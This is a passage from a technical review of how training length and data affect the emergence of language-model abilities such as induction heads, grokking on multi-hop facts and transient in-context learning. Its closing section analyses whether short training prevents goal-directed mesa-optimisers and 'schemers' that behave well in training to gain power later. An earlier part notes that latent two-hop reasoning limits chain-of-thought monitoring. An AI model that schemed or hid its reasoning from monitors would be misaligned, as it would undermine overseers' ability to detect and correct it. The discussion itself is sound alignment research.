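Chan and colleagues also found that the two kinds of learning could coexist when class frequency was proportional to 1/rank, as it roughly is for words. In Reddy's version, the network memorised the most common classes and used the context to classify the rest. When frequencies fell more steeply, the rare classes contributed too little to the loss for in-context learning to develop.

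The tokens-per-skill calculation helps explain why. If a million names each occur once in a billion tokens, then with the invented threshold of 100,000 uses, storing an association for any one of them would take 100 trillion tokens. Together, the names occur once in every 1,000 tokens, so a copying rule that works for all of them could form after 100 million tokens, provided the names recur within passages. A general mechanism can therefore form early from patterns that are far too rare to learn individually.

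Muşat and colleagues hypothesize that clustering may also help by bringing matching items closer together, which would shorten the effective context and reduce the dilution in their model.

### Do abilities follow the loss or the amount of training?

A rival view is that a model's loss determines its abilities, however long the model took to reach that loss. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text. On 12 sets of questions, checkpoints with the same loss scored about the same, whatever the size of the model. Another 28 models, trained from scratch on 33 to 500 billion tokens, followed the same pattern.

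On eight of the question sets, scores improved steadily from the start. On the other four, models did no better than chance until their loss fell to about 2.2 nats, and then began to improve. These four were MMLU, a Chinese equivalent called C-Eval, and the English and Chinese versions of a set of school mathematics problems. All-or-nothing scoring can make gradual progress look sudden, so Du and colleagues also measured the probability that the models gave to the right answers on MMLU and C-Eval. This probability began to improve at the same threshold.

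The quantization model partly implies this result. If all networks learn skills in the same order, a network's loss indicates how many it has learned, so two networks with the same loss have the same skills. The two views lead to different predictions for models of different sizes that have seen the same amount of text. The larger model usually has the lower loss, so if loss determines when an ability appears, the larger model should acquire it after fewer tokens. If the number of uses determines this instead, both models should acquire it after about the same number of tokens, unless the smaller one lacks the capacity.

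The evidence favours counting uses for basic mechanisms, since model size had no significant effect on when induction heads formed. Du and colleagues' results favour the loss for exam questions and mathematics. These findings don't conflict, because Du and colleagues saved checkpoints about 43 billion tokens apart, and most of the basic mechanisms form before the first checkpoint.

The two views also differ on what happens when developers change the training text. Making a one-in-a-billion pattern a thousand times more common would leave the average loss almost unchanged, but with the illustrative threshold, a network would learn the pattern from 100 billion tokens instead of 100 trillion. Du and colleagues kept the text, tokenizer and architecture fixed, so their experiments cannot test this. They also warn that losses on different corpora are not directly comparable.

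Models with equal scores can also use different mechanisms. Du and colleagues mention earlier work in which models with the same pretraining loss performed differently after further training on specific tasks, because of their architectures' inductive biases. They also suggest that a model may fit some patterns, such as addition, while still underfitting its training text as a whole. They compare this with grokking, in which a network generalises long after it has fitted its training data.

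### What frequency leaves out

Real skills are not as separate as the quantization model assumes. Michaud and colleagues followed individual tokens across Pythia models of increasing size and found that the loss on most of them fell at several sizes. They read this as a sign that most predictions draw on several skills, but acknowledge that learning may be gradual instead. They also note that skills may depend on one another. A common skill that builds on a rare one could only be learned after it.

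Using a single threshold τ also assumes that all skills are equally hard to learn, but the threshold can vary more than a thousandfold even for one mechanism. In the 64-token passages that Aoyama and colleagues used, copying gave the right answer for about 1.2 per cent of tokens, which means induction heads began to form after roughly 250,000 opportunities to use them. In Pythia's training text, copying was right for about 40 per cent of tokens, and induction heads began to form after about 330 million opportunities. Much of the difference probably comes from batch size, since Pythia had its opportunities over only about 390 updates, while the smaller model used by Aoyama and colleagues had its over 20,000 updates.

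*The semantic landscape paradigm for neural networks* (2023) bases its theory on difficulty instead of frequency. In this theory, a network must get past a barrier before it can learn something new, and the waiting time depends on the barrier's height. If barrier heights follow an exponential distribution, waiting times follow a power law, even if skill frequencies do not. Researchers therefore cannot tell from a smooth scaling curve whether the missing skills are rare or hard. The calculation τ/p_k is most useful for comparing patterns of similar difficulty, such as two facts of the same type, and much less reliable for comparing a fact with a circuit that has several interdependent parts.

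## Abilities that appear only with more data or longer training

To answer "When was Barack's wife born?", a model has to combine two facts: who Barack's wife is and when she was born. Language models often know both facts but fail to combine them unless they first write down the wife's name. Researchers use the term "implicit multi-hop reasoning" for answering such a question directly, with each fact counting as one hop. Experiments on this ability provide the strongest evidence that training can be too short for a mechanism to form.

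### Grokking on stored facts

In 2022, Power and colleagues discovered grokking, in which small transformers began to solve arithmetic problems that were not in their training data, long after they had fitted the problems that were.

In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) looked for the same delay in reasoning about facts. They invented 2,000 entities and gave each one 20 relations to other entities, for a total of 40,000 facts. They built two-hop questions from 95 per cent of these (the linked facts), while the other 5 per cent (the isolated facts) appeared in training only on their own. They then trained an eight-layer transformer on all the facts and about 274,000 two-hop questions, which was 7.2 for every linked fact and 38 per cent of those possible.

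The network answered more than 99 per cent of its training examples correctly after about 14,000 updates, or 23 passes over the data. Until then, its accuracy on new combinations of linked facts had never exceeded 9.2 per cent. That accuracy approached 100 per cent only after roughly 700,000 updates, around 50 times as many. On combinations of isolated facts, the network did not improve even after 2 million updates.

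Wang and colleagues trained their network for 700,000 updates, which took it through its data more than 1,100 times. Some language models, such as OLMo 1B, get that many updates, but they repeat their data far less.

### The memorising and generalising circuits

Wang and colleagues examined checkpoints from before, during and after this change. They used activation patching and the logit lens, which converts the activity in a middle layer into a ranking of tokens, as if that layer were the last.

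When the network first fits its training data, it most likely relies on a memorising circuit, which links the starting entity and the two relations directly to the answer. The generalising circuit makes two lookups instead. The lower layers find the intermediate entity, or bridge (Barack's wife, in the example). The upper layers then use the bridge and the second relation to look up the answer.

The middle layers already clearly represented the bridge, the result of the first lookup, when grokking began. The bridge's influence on the answer grew during grokking, so the slow part was learning the second lookup.

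It is not obvious why a network that already answers every training question should change at all. Wang and colleagues explain it by how much each circuit has to store. If there are A linked facts and φ two-hop training questions per fact, then

N_mem = (1 + φ) · A

N_gen ≤ 2A

where N_mem and N_gen are the numbers of items in the memorising and generalising circuits. The second number is at most 2A because the generalising circuit needs one copy of each fact for the first lookup and another for the second. At φ = 7.2, the memorising circuit stores at least four times as much. Training usually includes weight decay, which continually shrinks the weights and so favours the solution that stores less. As this explanation implies, stronger weight decay made grokking faster.

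A higher φ also shortened the delay. At φ = 18, the network reached 96.7 per cent accuracy on new combinations before it had finished fitting its training set. This case is extreme because each linked fact allows only about 19 two-hop questions, so the training set contained nearly all of them. Adding entities at the same φ did not change the delay, measured in passes over the data.

The two lookups also explain the failure on isolated facts. Training never requires the second lookup to retrieve an isolated fact, so the upper layers don't store a copy of it, even with longer training.

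The network did better when it had to compare two entities, for instance by age. It again generalised only after long training, but this time it also succeeded with isolated facts. The lower layers can look up both ages at once and leave only the comparison to the upper layers, so the network needs only one copy of each fact. The failure in the first task therefore comes from having to look up facts one after the other in layers that do not share parameters. A version that shared parameters between layers did better on combinations of isolated facts.

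### Better examples can replace longer training

Later experiments identified which training examples matter. In *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025) extended the same set-up and found a further stage. After learning to combine linked facts, their network slowly learned to answer questions that began with an isolated fact and ended with a linked one, but it never learned to answer questions that began with a linked fact and ended with an isolated one.

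They then removed every training question that used certain linked facts as the second hop. The network could still use those facts as the first hop, but it failed on new questions that needed them as the second. Facts that appeared more often as a second hop became usable in that position sooner, which fits the general tendency of networks to learn common patterns first.

In *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked whether such long training is necessary. They used a transformer that shares parameters between layers, so the second lookup can draw on the same stored facts as the first. With the usual data, this network fitted its training set after about 100,000 updates, but its answers about isolated facts became reliable only after a million. When the training data also included questions that paired each isolated fact with linked facts, in both first and second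 place, the network reached the same solution within 300,000 updates. It found the bridge in its middle layers, as the grokked network did, and was equally good at using new facts.

Adding only the questions whose second fact was isolated still produced a late jump in accuracy, but the network no longer found the bridge on the way to its answers. A late jump in accuracy is therefore not enough to show that the generalising circuit has formed.

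Even the genuine circuit was of limited use for new knowledge. When He and colleagues taught the grokked network 2,000 new facts, it could use them as a first hop almost at once, but using them as a second hop took either another long period of training or many more examples. They caution that these results may not hold for ordinary transformers, whose layers do not share parameters.

In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) found a similar limit with ordinary sentences. They trained a 124-million-parameter model from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a friend and an enemy. The model recalled single facts with about 97 per cent accuracy but correctly answered only about 1 per cent of questions such as when someone's friend was born. Models with 354 and 774 million parameters did no better.

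Karmim and colleagues then added two-hop statements about some of the people to the pretraining text. In the best of nine formats, accuracy on new two-hop questions about those people rose to 76 per cent. For everyone else, it stayed at 1 to 2 per cent in all nine formats. Statements that named the friend did not help alone, because the model needed examples that linked the person directly to the friend's birthday.

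These results suggest that training duration matters less than the grokking experiment implies. A network can quickly learn to combine facts if the training text contains enough of them in the right positions, but otherwise it may never learn to. In ordinary pretraining, however, longer runs usually include more varied text, so a short run can still leave out examples the model needs.

### How data requirements grow with the number of hops

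*Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (Yao, Du and colleagues, 2025) measures how many examples longer chains require. Its larger data set has 500 people in five groups of 100. Each person has 20 relations, such as "instructor" or "teacher", to people in the next group. The training text includes all these facts and a random sample of questions such as "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?" The test uses questions left out of that sample.

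A question can start from any of 100 people and use any of 20 relations at each hop, so there are 100 · 20^k possible k-hop questions. Yao and colleagues counted a task as learned when a model the size of GPT-2 small exceeded 80 per cent accuracy.

| Hops | Possible questions | Smallest successful training sample | Share of possible questions | Smallest sample with a curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
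| 2 | 40,000 | 20,000 | 50% | not applicable |
| 3 | 800,000 | 200,000 | 25% | 40,000 |
| 4 | 16 million | 2 million | 12.5% | 100,000 |

Each extra hop required ten times as many questions. In a smaller data set with ten relations, the requirement went from 4,000 to 20,000 to 80,000. Yao and colleagues describe this growth as exponential, which is plausible but is based on three chain lengths and widely spaced sample sizes. In the larger data set, accuracy on four hops was 6.3 per cent with 1 million questions and 100 per cent with 2 million, and they tested no sizes in between. Their smallest sample for two hops was 20,000, so that task may need fewer.

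Training lasted 20,000 updates in every case except the larger four-hop task, which had 40,000. Models given more questions therefore saw each one fewer times, and they learned from the variety. They also learned sooner. On the three-hop task, for example, a model with 400,000 questions reached 100 per cent accuracy by update 5,000, when a model with 200,000 was at about 10 per cent.

To test why longer chains need so much data, Yao and colleagues allowed only one relation at each of the first two hops of the four-hop task. This left 40,000 possible questions, as in the two-hop task, and 20,000 were again enough. The model still had to link four facts, so it needs most of the extra data because of the number of possible combinations of relations.

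Activation patching showed that the trained model looks up one person after another in successively deeper layers, so longer chains need deeper networks. On the smaller data set, a three-layer network scored 96 per cent on two hops, 55 per cent on three and 38 per cent on four. A five-layer network scored at least 95 per cent for all three chain lengths.

Yao and colleagues also proved a lower bound on the number of layers, L, for some sets of relations:

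L ≥ k / (8pdH)

Here p is the number of bits of precision, d is the width of the residual stream and H is the number of heads per layer. The proof assumes that attention does not depend on the person the question starts from. For GPT-2 small at 16-bit precision, 8pdH is about 1.2 million, so the bound would not require a second layer until a chain had more than a million hops. The evidence that short chains need depth therefore comes from the experiments.

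A curriculum greatly reduced the amount of data the model needed to learn the four-hop task. The model trained first on two-hop questions, then on two- and three-hop questions together, and finally on two-, three- and four-hop questions. It learned the task from 100,000 four-hop questions and 132,000 shorter ones, instead of the 2 million it had needed before. When Yao and colleagues mixed the shorter questions in from the start, with the same total number of updates, the model still needed 2 million, so the order itself mattered. The curriculum let the model form the early lookups first and add to them in later stages, rather than build the whole chain at once.

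Ordinary pretraining, which mixes easy and hard text, is closer to the second arrangement. Pretraining on general text did not help much either. A pretrained GPT-2 needed as many questions as a model trained from scratch on the larger data set, and more on the smaller one. Models with up to about 770 million parameters showed the same growth.

### Grokking when each text appears once

All these networks trained for many passes over small, artificial data sets. Training in a single pass could remove the delay, because a model that cannot memorise its data has to generalise to fit it.

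Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, provide some support for this idea. They trained small transformers on division in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around after reaching a prime p. They also measured how long each model took to memorise random data with the same information content. The number of epochs was roughly

T_mem ≈ 12.07 · e^(11.1 · f)

where f is the information in the data divided by the amount the model can store, about 0.785 bits per parameter. If the data would fill half the model's capacity, memorising it takes about 3,100 epochs. If the data would fill a tenth, it takes 37.

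Large models memorised the division problems first and generalised later. Smaller ones generalised with no delay, even when they had room to memorise the whole training set, because memorising would have taken them longer. On this account, grokking occurs when a network can memorise faster than it can generalise. Both speeds also depend on the amount of data. For p = 197 and p = 199, no model size showed a delay in all ten runs.

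A model trained on thousands of tokens per parameter has far too little capacity to memorise them all. If the pattern seen in modular arithmetic carries over, the model should usually generalise as it learns, without a long delay. Exceptions are most likely where the training text repeats the same passages many times.

Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, nevertheless report grokking in OLMoE. At ten checkpoints, they measured loss on 10,000 training passages and accuracy on 10,000 benchmark questions, covering mathematics, code, common sense and scientific text. They counted a passage as memorised once its loss was low and stayed close to its final value. Some groups of passages were memorised by 125,000 updates (0.5 trillion tokens), others only by 615,000 (2.6 trillion). Accuracy on related questions rose later, and the delay was longer for groups that took longer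 to memorise. They call this local grokking because the model does not change all at once.

This is weaker evidence than the experiments on invented facts. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the loss on a passage can settle before the model has read it, in which case the model is already generalising from similar text rather than memorising the passage. They also grouped the benchmark questions by when the model's answers became consistently correct, which guarantees a jump in accuracy at that point. The length of the delay then depends on how they matched questions to passages, which they did by similarity of wording and meaning.

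They found better evidence of continued change in OLMoE's routing, which selects the subnetworks that process each input in each layer. After the loss on a group of passages had settled, the routes for different passages kept becoming more alike. Measures of this change correlated with benchmark accuracy at 0.92 to 0.99 in absolute value. However, these correlations used at most ten checkpoints, and any two quantities that change steadily over time will correlate. The result fits the earlier finding that features and attention heads keep developing after performance levels off.

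### Two-hop failures in fine-tuned models

In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) tested fully pretrained models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o. They fine-tuned each on facts about 693 invented chains, such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing". For 450 of the chains, the training data also included the two-hop question, answered both directly and step by step. On the other 243 chains, the models recalled the individual facts, but their direct answers to two-hop questions were no better than chance.

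Trillions of tokens of pretraining had therefore not produced a general ability to combine any two stored facts. This does not show that fine-tuning was too short, because no training question had used the facts in the 243 test chains as a second hop. Wang and colleagues' network could not combine such isolated facts even after 2 million updates. Balesni and colleagues also tried to make Llama 3 store the first facts in earlier layers than the second, and to reward it for representing the bridge internally, but neither change worked.

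The models did succeed when both facts appeared in the same training document or in the prompt. They could also often combine an invented fact with a real one. For example, after learning that Kevin's favourite programming language is Python, a model could answer who created Kevin's favourite programming language, possibly because pretraining had already included facts about Python in many two-hop contexts.

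Success on real facts can also be misleading, because a model may have seen the answer to the whole question. The survey *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which performance fell by nearly a factor of three when researchers removed questions that models could answer by directly associating the first entity with the answer.

### Writing out the steps

A model that lacks an internal circuit for combining two facts may still be able to answer a question that requires both by writing out its reasoning (chain of thought). In Balesni and colleagues' experiment, fine-tuned models that failed when they answered directly did well on the same questions when they reasoned step by step.

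Writing out the steps helps because it splits one hard computation into several easy ones. Once the model has written "Hay", the name enters the network again at the first layer. The model can then look up Hay's birthplace as a single fact, so it doesn't need a second copy of that fact in its upper layers. The number of layers also doesn't limit the length of the chain, because each written step gets a new pass through the whole network. Pan and colleagues describe attention heads that support this process by attending to earlier written steps and carrying their results forward.

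Writing out each step should also reduce the amount of training data required. Yao and colleagues' larger data set has 16 million possible four-hop questions but only 10,000 facts. A model that writes out each step needs to know the facts and how to chain them, and Balesni and colleagues' models learned to chain facts from 450 worked examples.

This reply has limits, because a model still has to select which steps to write. According to Pan and colleagues, written reasoning helps mainly with mathematics and logic. It often adds little on questions that depend on knowledge and lowers accuracy on some tasks. In one study of planning with toy blocks, it helped only when the examples in the prompt closely resembled the problem, and the benefit shrank as problems became more complex.

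Wang and colleagues tested models on a task that required a long search. The models had to compare two entities whose attributes were not stated directly, using chains of other comparisons. Their grokked transformer scored 99.3 per cent. GPT-4-Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, with the relevant facts in their prompts, scored 31 and 12 per cent when they wrote out their reasoning. Guessing would score 33 per cent, but Gemini usually concluded that the question had no definite answer. Both models predate the common use of reinforcement learning to train long written reasoning, so the scores are a poor guide to current systems.

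People and other programs can also read written steps, unlike internal ones. Balesni and colleagues studied two-hop questions partly because, if models had to write out even simple reasoning, a monitor could read the plans behind complex harmful actions. Their mixed results do not justify relying on such monitoring, because the models sometimes combined facts without writing anything down.

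## When longer training removes in-context learning

In the grokking experiments on invented facts, long training replaced memorised answers with a more general method. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) found the reverse in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*. Their networks first learned to take answers from the context, but after much longer training they relied on memory instead. Stopping the training early would have preserved their ability to use the context.

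### A task with two solutions

The experiment builds on the labelled-image task that Chan, Santoro and colleagues used in 2022. Each sequence contains eight images of handwritten characters, each followed by its label, and then a ninth image for the network to label. Three of the eight show the same character as the ninth, and another three show a second character, so the network can't succeed by picking the most frequent label. The network can find a matching image and copy its label (in-context learning). Because every character keeps its label throughout training, the network can instead memorise the labels of all 1,600 characters (in-weights learning).

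Either method gives perfect accuracy on the training task, so Singh and colleagues used two other tests to tell them apart. In the first, the context shows two characters labelled 0 and 1 at random for each sequence, so memorised labels don't help and guessing gives 50 per cent accuracy. In the second, the labels are the usual ones but no image in the context matches the last one, so the model can only use labels it has memorised.

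The 2022 study had stopped training after 500,000 updates, when in-context learning looked stable on data of this kind. Accuracy on the first test had not reached its peak by then. Singh and colleagues ran most of their experiments for 50 million updates and found that in-context learning peaked and then disappeared. In-weights learning slowly improved and the training loss kept falling, so the disappearance was not visible in the loss curve.

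Making the network deeper had no consistent effect on the decline. Wider networks and networks trained on more characters lost the ability more slowly. When character frequencies were proportional to 1/rank, as word frequencies are, in-context learning peaked much later and declined gently. Singh and colleagues also replaced the images with the vectors that Llama models use to represent tokens, and in-context learning still faded.

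L2 regularisation, which penalises large weights, stopped the decline in in-context learning throughout training. In-weights learning faded instead, which suggests that the in-context circuit needs smaller weights. But too strong a penalty brought the decline back. In Wang and colleagues' grokking experiments, weight decay similarly favoured the general solution.

Applying the penalty only to the attention layers didn't help preserve in-context learning, but applying it to the MLPs or the part of the network that encodes images did. Earlier research had located stored associations mainly in MLPs, so this supports the view that in-context learning fades because it competes with memorisation.

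It is less obvious why memory replaces copying, which already solves the task. Singh and colleagues suggest that attention always leaves a little weight on the wrong images, so copying can't reduce the loss to zero.

### A strategy that first helps and then takes over

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, reproduced the decline in a two-layer transformer without MLPs, using 12,800 characters and only two labelled images before the one to be classified. A hybrid strategy replaced in-context learning. The network had memorised which label belongs to each character, but could only give a label that appeared in the context. The final network answered correctly 98.7 per cent of the time when the right label was in the context but next to the wrong image, and did little better than chance when the right label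 was missing.

They swapped the two labels in the context to find out which strategy dominated at each point in training. Suppose character X normally has label 24 and Y has 25, but the context pairs X with 25 and Y with 24. When asked about X, a network that learns from the context answers 25, and one that uses the hybrid strategy answers 24. Both strategies were present from about 3 million to 20 million sequences (roughly 94,000 to 625,000 updates at 32 sequences per batch), as the balance shifted from learning from the context to the hybrid strategy. By the end of this period, the network had been asked about each character about 1,600 times.

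The two strategies share most of their circuitry. In-context learning uses the usual induction circuit, in which first-layer heads attend to the previous token. Under the hybrid strategy, those heads attend to the current token instead. The second layer hardly changes and still finds a label and copies it. When Singh and colleagues put the final second layer into earlier checkpoints, those checkpoints behaved almost as before, except in the first phase of training. When they put the first layer from an early checkpoint into later ones, the later checkpoints behaved like the early one.

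This sharing helps in-context learning form. A new network trained on sequences with random labels, which only in-context learning can solve, got stuck on a long plateau. It learned quickly when it had the final second layer from the ordinary training run.

That layer might have been useful only because in-context learning had shaped it earlier, so Singh and colleagues trained another network on sequences that only the hybrid strategy could solve. Its second layer enabled in-context learning if they took it after about 10 to 32 million training sequences, but not earlier or later. Once the hybrid strategy had fully formed, switching the network to the ordinary data did not produce in-context learning. They call this mixture of cooperation and competition "coopetition".

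They captured it in a small model with the loss

L = (‖a\*⊗b\*⊗c\* − a⊗b⊗c‖² + μ) · ‖d\*⊗b\*⊗c\* − d⊗b⊗c‖² + α‖a⊗d‖²

The vectors b and c stand for the shared second layer, a for the first-layer part of in-context learning, and d for the first-layer part of the hybrid strategy. Stars mark the target values. The symbol ⊗ multiplies every entry of one vector by every entry of the next, so a circuit works only when all its parts do. The first bracket can't fall below μ, so only the hybrid strategy can bring the loss to zero. The last term penalises the network for keeping both a and d. In the simulation, a had 20 entries and d had 160, so a was faster to learn. The in-context circuit formed first, and then a shrank back to zero as d grew.

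If μ is zero, the faster strategy remains permanently. This suggested that in-context learning would last if copying were as accurate as memory. Singh and colleagues tested this by using the same image in the context and at the end of the sequence, instead of two different drawings of one character. In-context learning then persisted in the small network and showed no sign of declining in the 12-layer network from the 2023 study. This successful prediction is better evidence for the model than its fit to curves that its designers had already seen.

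### When memory should win

Chan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Understanding In-Context vs. In-Weight Learning*, explain the decline by comparing errors. In their theory, a network learns one predictor that uses memory and one that uses the context, and for each item it comes to rely on whichever is more accurate. A standard memory-based predictor gives label i the probability

p_i = (N_i + ½) / (N + C/2)

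where C is the number of possible labels, N is how often the item has come up in training, and N_i is how often it had label i. With ten labels, an item that always has the same one gets a probability of 70 per cent for the right answer after 10 occurrences and 96 per cent after 100.

The context predictor averages the labels in the context, giving more weight to those of similar items. Some weight always goes to irrelevant labels, so its loss can't fall to zero. With the settings Chan and colleagues use to illustrate their bounds, the loss is at least 0.127 nats when four of eight labels are irrelevant, however long training lasts. The memory-based predictor has a lower loss than that after 33 occurrences.

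On this account, in-context learning fades item by item, starting with common items. One experiment used 20 common characters and 1,603 rare ones. Each rare character had appeared about 200 times after 100,000 updates, while each common one reached that count within a few hundred updates. In-context learning appeared and then faded for the rare characters but never appeared for the common ones.

In-context learning should therefore decline when memory ends up more accurate than the context. Ordinary text gives memory one advantage, because the beginning of a document has no earlier text to use. Which is more accurate also depends on how labels vary. If an item has two possible labels and takes the less common one 10 per cent of the time, independently at each occurrence, memory is wrong 10 per cent of the time and copying is wrong 18 per cent of the time. If the label instead stays the same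 within a sequence and varies only between sequences, copying is always right and memory is still wrong 10 per cent of the time. Many names in ordinary text are like the second case. For example, "the captain" is usually one person throughout a story and someone else in the next.

The theory doesn't predict what happens when both methods can be perfect, as in the 2023 experiment. Chan and colleagues trained two networks on such data for millions of updates. With handwritten characters, in-context learning weakened after a few million updates but never vanished. With artificial data, it didn't weaken. They think how hard copying was may explain the difference, because every example in the artificial contexts was relevant, but only half of the handwritten ones were.

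Another of their results shows that relative accuracy can't be the whole explanation. With very noisy images, in-context learning faded even though memory never became more accurate than the context.

### Evidence from real language models

In 2023, Singh and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet documented such a decline in a large language model. The Pythia results don't show one either. Individual heads stop performing induction during training, but Yin and Steinhardt found that few-shot accuracy kept improving until the end of the run. Natural text has several of the properties that delayed the decline in small networks, including many rare items, and developers commonly use weight decay. However, the Pythia results are weak evidence about models trained on 50 times as much text.

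The evidence that in-context learning declines is better when the training data change. Chan and colleagues fine-tuned Gemini Nano 1, a Google model with 1.8 billion parameters, to memorise where eight people live. They then asked where each person lives, after a sentence saying that the person lives in an invented city called Kjheergg. The original model answered "Kjheergg" all eight times. The fine-tuned model did so four times, gave the memorised city twice, and produced a garbled name twice. The experiment is tiny and tests facts that the model was deliberately drilled on, but it shows that a real model can answer from memory even when the context contradicts it.

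Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe (2025), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models under Continued Pretraining for Language Adaptation*, studied a larger change by continuing to pretrain existing models on a new language, with or without some English text. Without English, the models lost in-context learning early on. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the loss could be almost total within 2,000 updates. Including English made no difference to how well the models predicted held-out text, so the damage was again not visible in the usual measure of progress. The cause was an abrupt change of data, though, and a longer run on the original mixture might have done no harm.

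### Over-trained models and later fine-tuning

Long pretraining can also do harm that appears only when developers fine-tune the model. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025), Springer, Goyal and colleagues fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo 1B to follow instructions. The checkpoint trained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the one trained on 2.3 trillion before fine-tuning but worse afterwards, by up to 3 per cent on a test of following instructions and about 2 per cent on science questions. They saw no such reversal in 7-billion-parameter OLMo models trained on up to 3 trillion tokens, but those models had far fewer training tokens per parameter.

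Springer and colleagues attribute the harm to models becoming more sensitive to changes in their weights as training continues. They trained models with 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens, then added random noise to the finished weights. The same amount of noise did more damage to models that had trained for longer, and eventually the added damage outweighed the benefit of the extra training.

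A simple linear network shows how this can happen. It learns features one at a time, the strongest first. After noise, learning the nth feature changes the loss by at least

(2dγ² − σ_n) · σ_n

where σ_n is the feature's strength, d is the width of the network and γ² is the variance of the noise. Each new feature improves prediction but gives the noise something else to disrupt. Once the remaining features are weaker than 2dγ², learning more of them leaves the noisy network worse off.

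Fine-tuning with smaller updates reduces the damage but can also prevent the model from learning the new task. Springer and colleagues fine-tuned 30-million-parameter models on six tasks, choosing the best learning rate for each. Longer pretraining still eventually made the models worse at predicting general text after fine-tuning on four of the tasks. On two tasks, it also made them worse at the task itself.

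The number of tokens may be only part of the cause, because later public checkpoints have usually also trained at lower learning rates. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, separated the two effects using SmolLM3-3B, whose developers kept the learning rate constant for most of the run and lowered it near the end. The model's sensitivity to noise stayed level until the rate fell and then rose sharply, and fine-tuning began to do more damage at the same point. Rofin and colleagues don't claim to have proved causation. The final learning rate also can't explain everything, since Springer and colleagues lowered it to zero in all their small models, and those trained longer were still more sensitive.

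In *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 1 and 8 billion parameters without lowering the learning rate after its initial rise. The larger model finished pretraining with a loss 0.127 nats higher than the best conventional schedule gave, but after fine-tuning its average score was 1.1 points higher than with any conventional schedule. The smaller model's advantage was only 0.3 points. Models trained on 2 trillion tokens showed the same pattern. The larger model's extra loss is greater than the 0.075 nats that separate Chinchilla from convergence on the re-fitted constants, so a model can stop further from its lowest loss than Chinchilla did and still be better to fine-tune.

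## The argument that short training prevents goal-directed agents

Developers stop pretraining while the loss is still falling, so some mechanisms that more training would produce never form. Consistent pursuit of a goal may be one of the things a network would learn only with more training, which would be some reassurance about AI risk.

The concern behind this argument usually takes the form given in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). The paper introduced the term mesa-optimisation for the case in which a trained network is itself an optimiser. Such a network, called a mesa-optimiser, searches for outputs that serve an internal objective, which may differ from the one its developers trained it on.

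In steps, the argument from short training is:

1. Developers stop training language models before convergence.
2. A network becomes a coherent goal-directed agent, if it ever does, only after more training than that.
3. Nothing else in the making of a language model, such as the choice of text or a later phase of training, produces such an agent sooner.
4. Therefore the language models that developers actually build are not coherent goal-directed agents.

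Premise 1 is true, but the gap is often only a few per cent of the loss. Premise 3 leaves out reinforcement learning, which developers now apply after pretraining, so the argument applies at most to the pretrained model.

People could defend premise 2 for three different reasons. Training may contain too few updates for a goal-directed mechanism to form. The pressure toward the lowest loss may be too weak to select such a mechanism over cruder ones that predict almost as well. Or training may end before it resolves the conflicts between a network's many separate habits, leaving a system that pursues different things in different situations.

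One of these reasons can weaken while the other stays the same. A developer who halves the batch size doubles the number of updates for the same text, and the final loss may hardly change. A slow mechanism then has more updates in which to form, but training doesn't favor it any more strongly.

### Too few updates

Language models get many updates during training. OLMo 1B had about 1.45 million. In Pythia, induction heads begin to form after roughly 390 updates, and function vector heads appear after about 16,000. If a shortage of updates prevents goal-directed mechanisms from forming, those mechanisms must need far more updates than either type of head.

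They might. A system that chooses actions by their expected effects needs a representation of its objective, knowledge of what leads to what, a way to compare options, and a connection from the result to its output. Suppose none of these parts improves prediction until all of them exist. The earlier calculation, in which training has to bring a product of small numbers to 1, shows how much that would matter. With n numbers that all start at ε, the time before the product jumps is roughly

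t ≈ 1 / ((n − 2) · ε^(n−2)), for n of 3 or more

When each number starts at 0.01, training takes about 100 units of time with three numbers, 5,000 with four, and 333,000 with five. By the same ratio, if a circuit with three such parts formed after 390 updates, one with five could need 1.3 million, which is nearly the whole of OLMo 1B's training run.

But the parts of a planner are probably useful separately. Knowing what leads to what helps a network predict almost any text. Representing what a character wants also helps, because it makes the character's next move easier to guess. Both could form long before anything uses them to choose actions, and training would then only have to add the missing connections. In the same calculation, when the other numbers already equal 1, the last one needs little more than one unit of time.

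The experiments on combining two stored facts give the best evidence that a mechanism can need more updates than most runs contain, since one network took about 700,000. They also suggest that better-chosen examples could replace much of the training, so the number of updates is often not the main limit. A planner that works from stored knowledge would have to combine facts in much the same way, so whether it forms may depend more on which examples the text contains than on the length of the run. Without a measurement of how many updates a goal-directed mechanism needs, early stopping gives no reason to think it needs more than a million.

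### Too little pressure toward the lowest loss

A mechanism that has time to form may still improve prediction too little for training to produce it. Suppose planning improved prediction by 0.02 nats on one token in fifty, compared with simpler habits. The average loss would fall by 0.0004 nats, about half a per cent of the 0.075-nat gap between Chinchilla and convergence under the re-fitted constants. Training could easily end before the model learned to plan.

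Alignment researchers have argued about how much weight such differences deserve. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Joe Carlsmith considers whether training will produce schemers, models that perform well in training to gain power later. In the online discussion of his report, Alex Turner objected that people often describe two algorithms in English, judge informally which would reach the lower loss, and conclude that training favours that one. Turner thinks loss does not constrain training so tightly.

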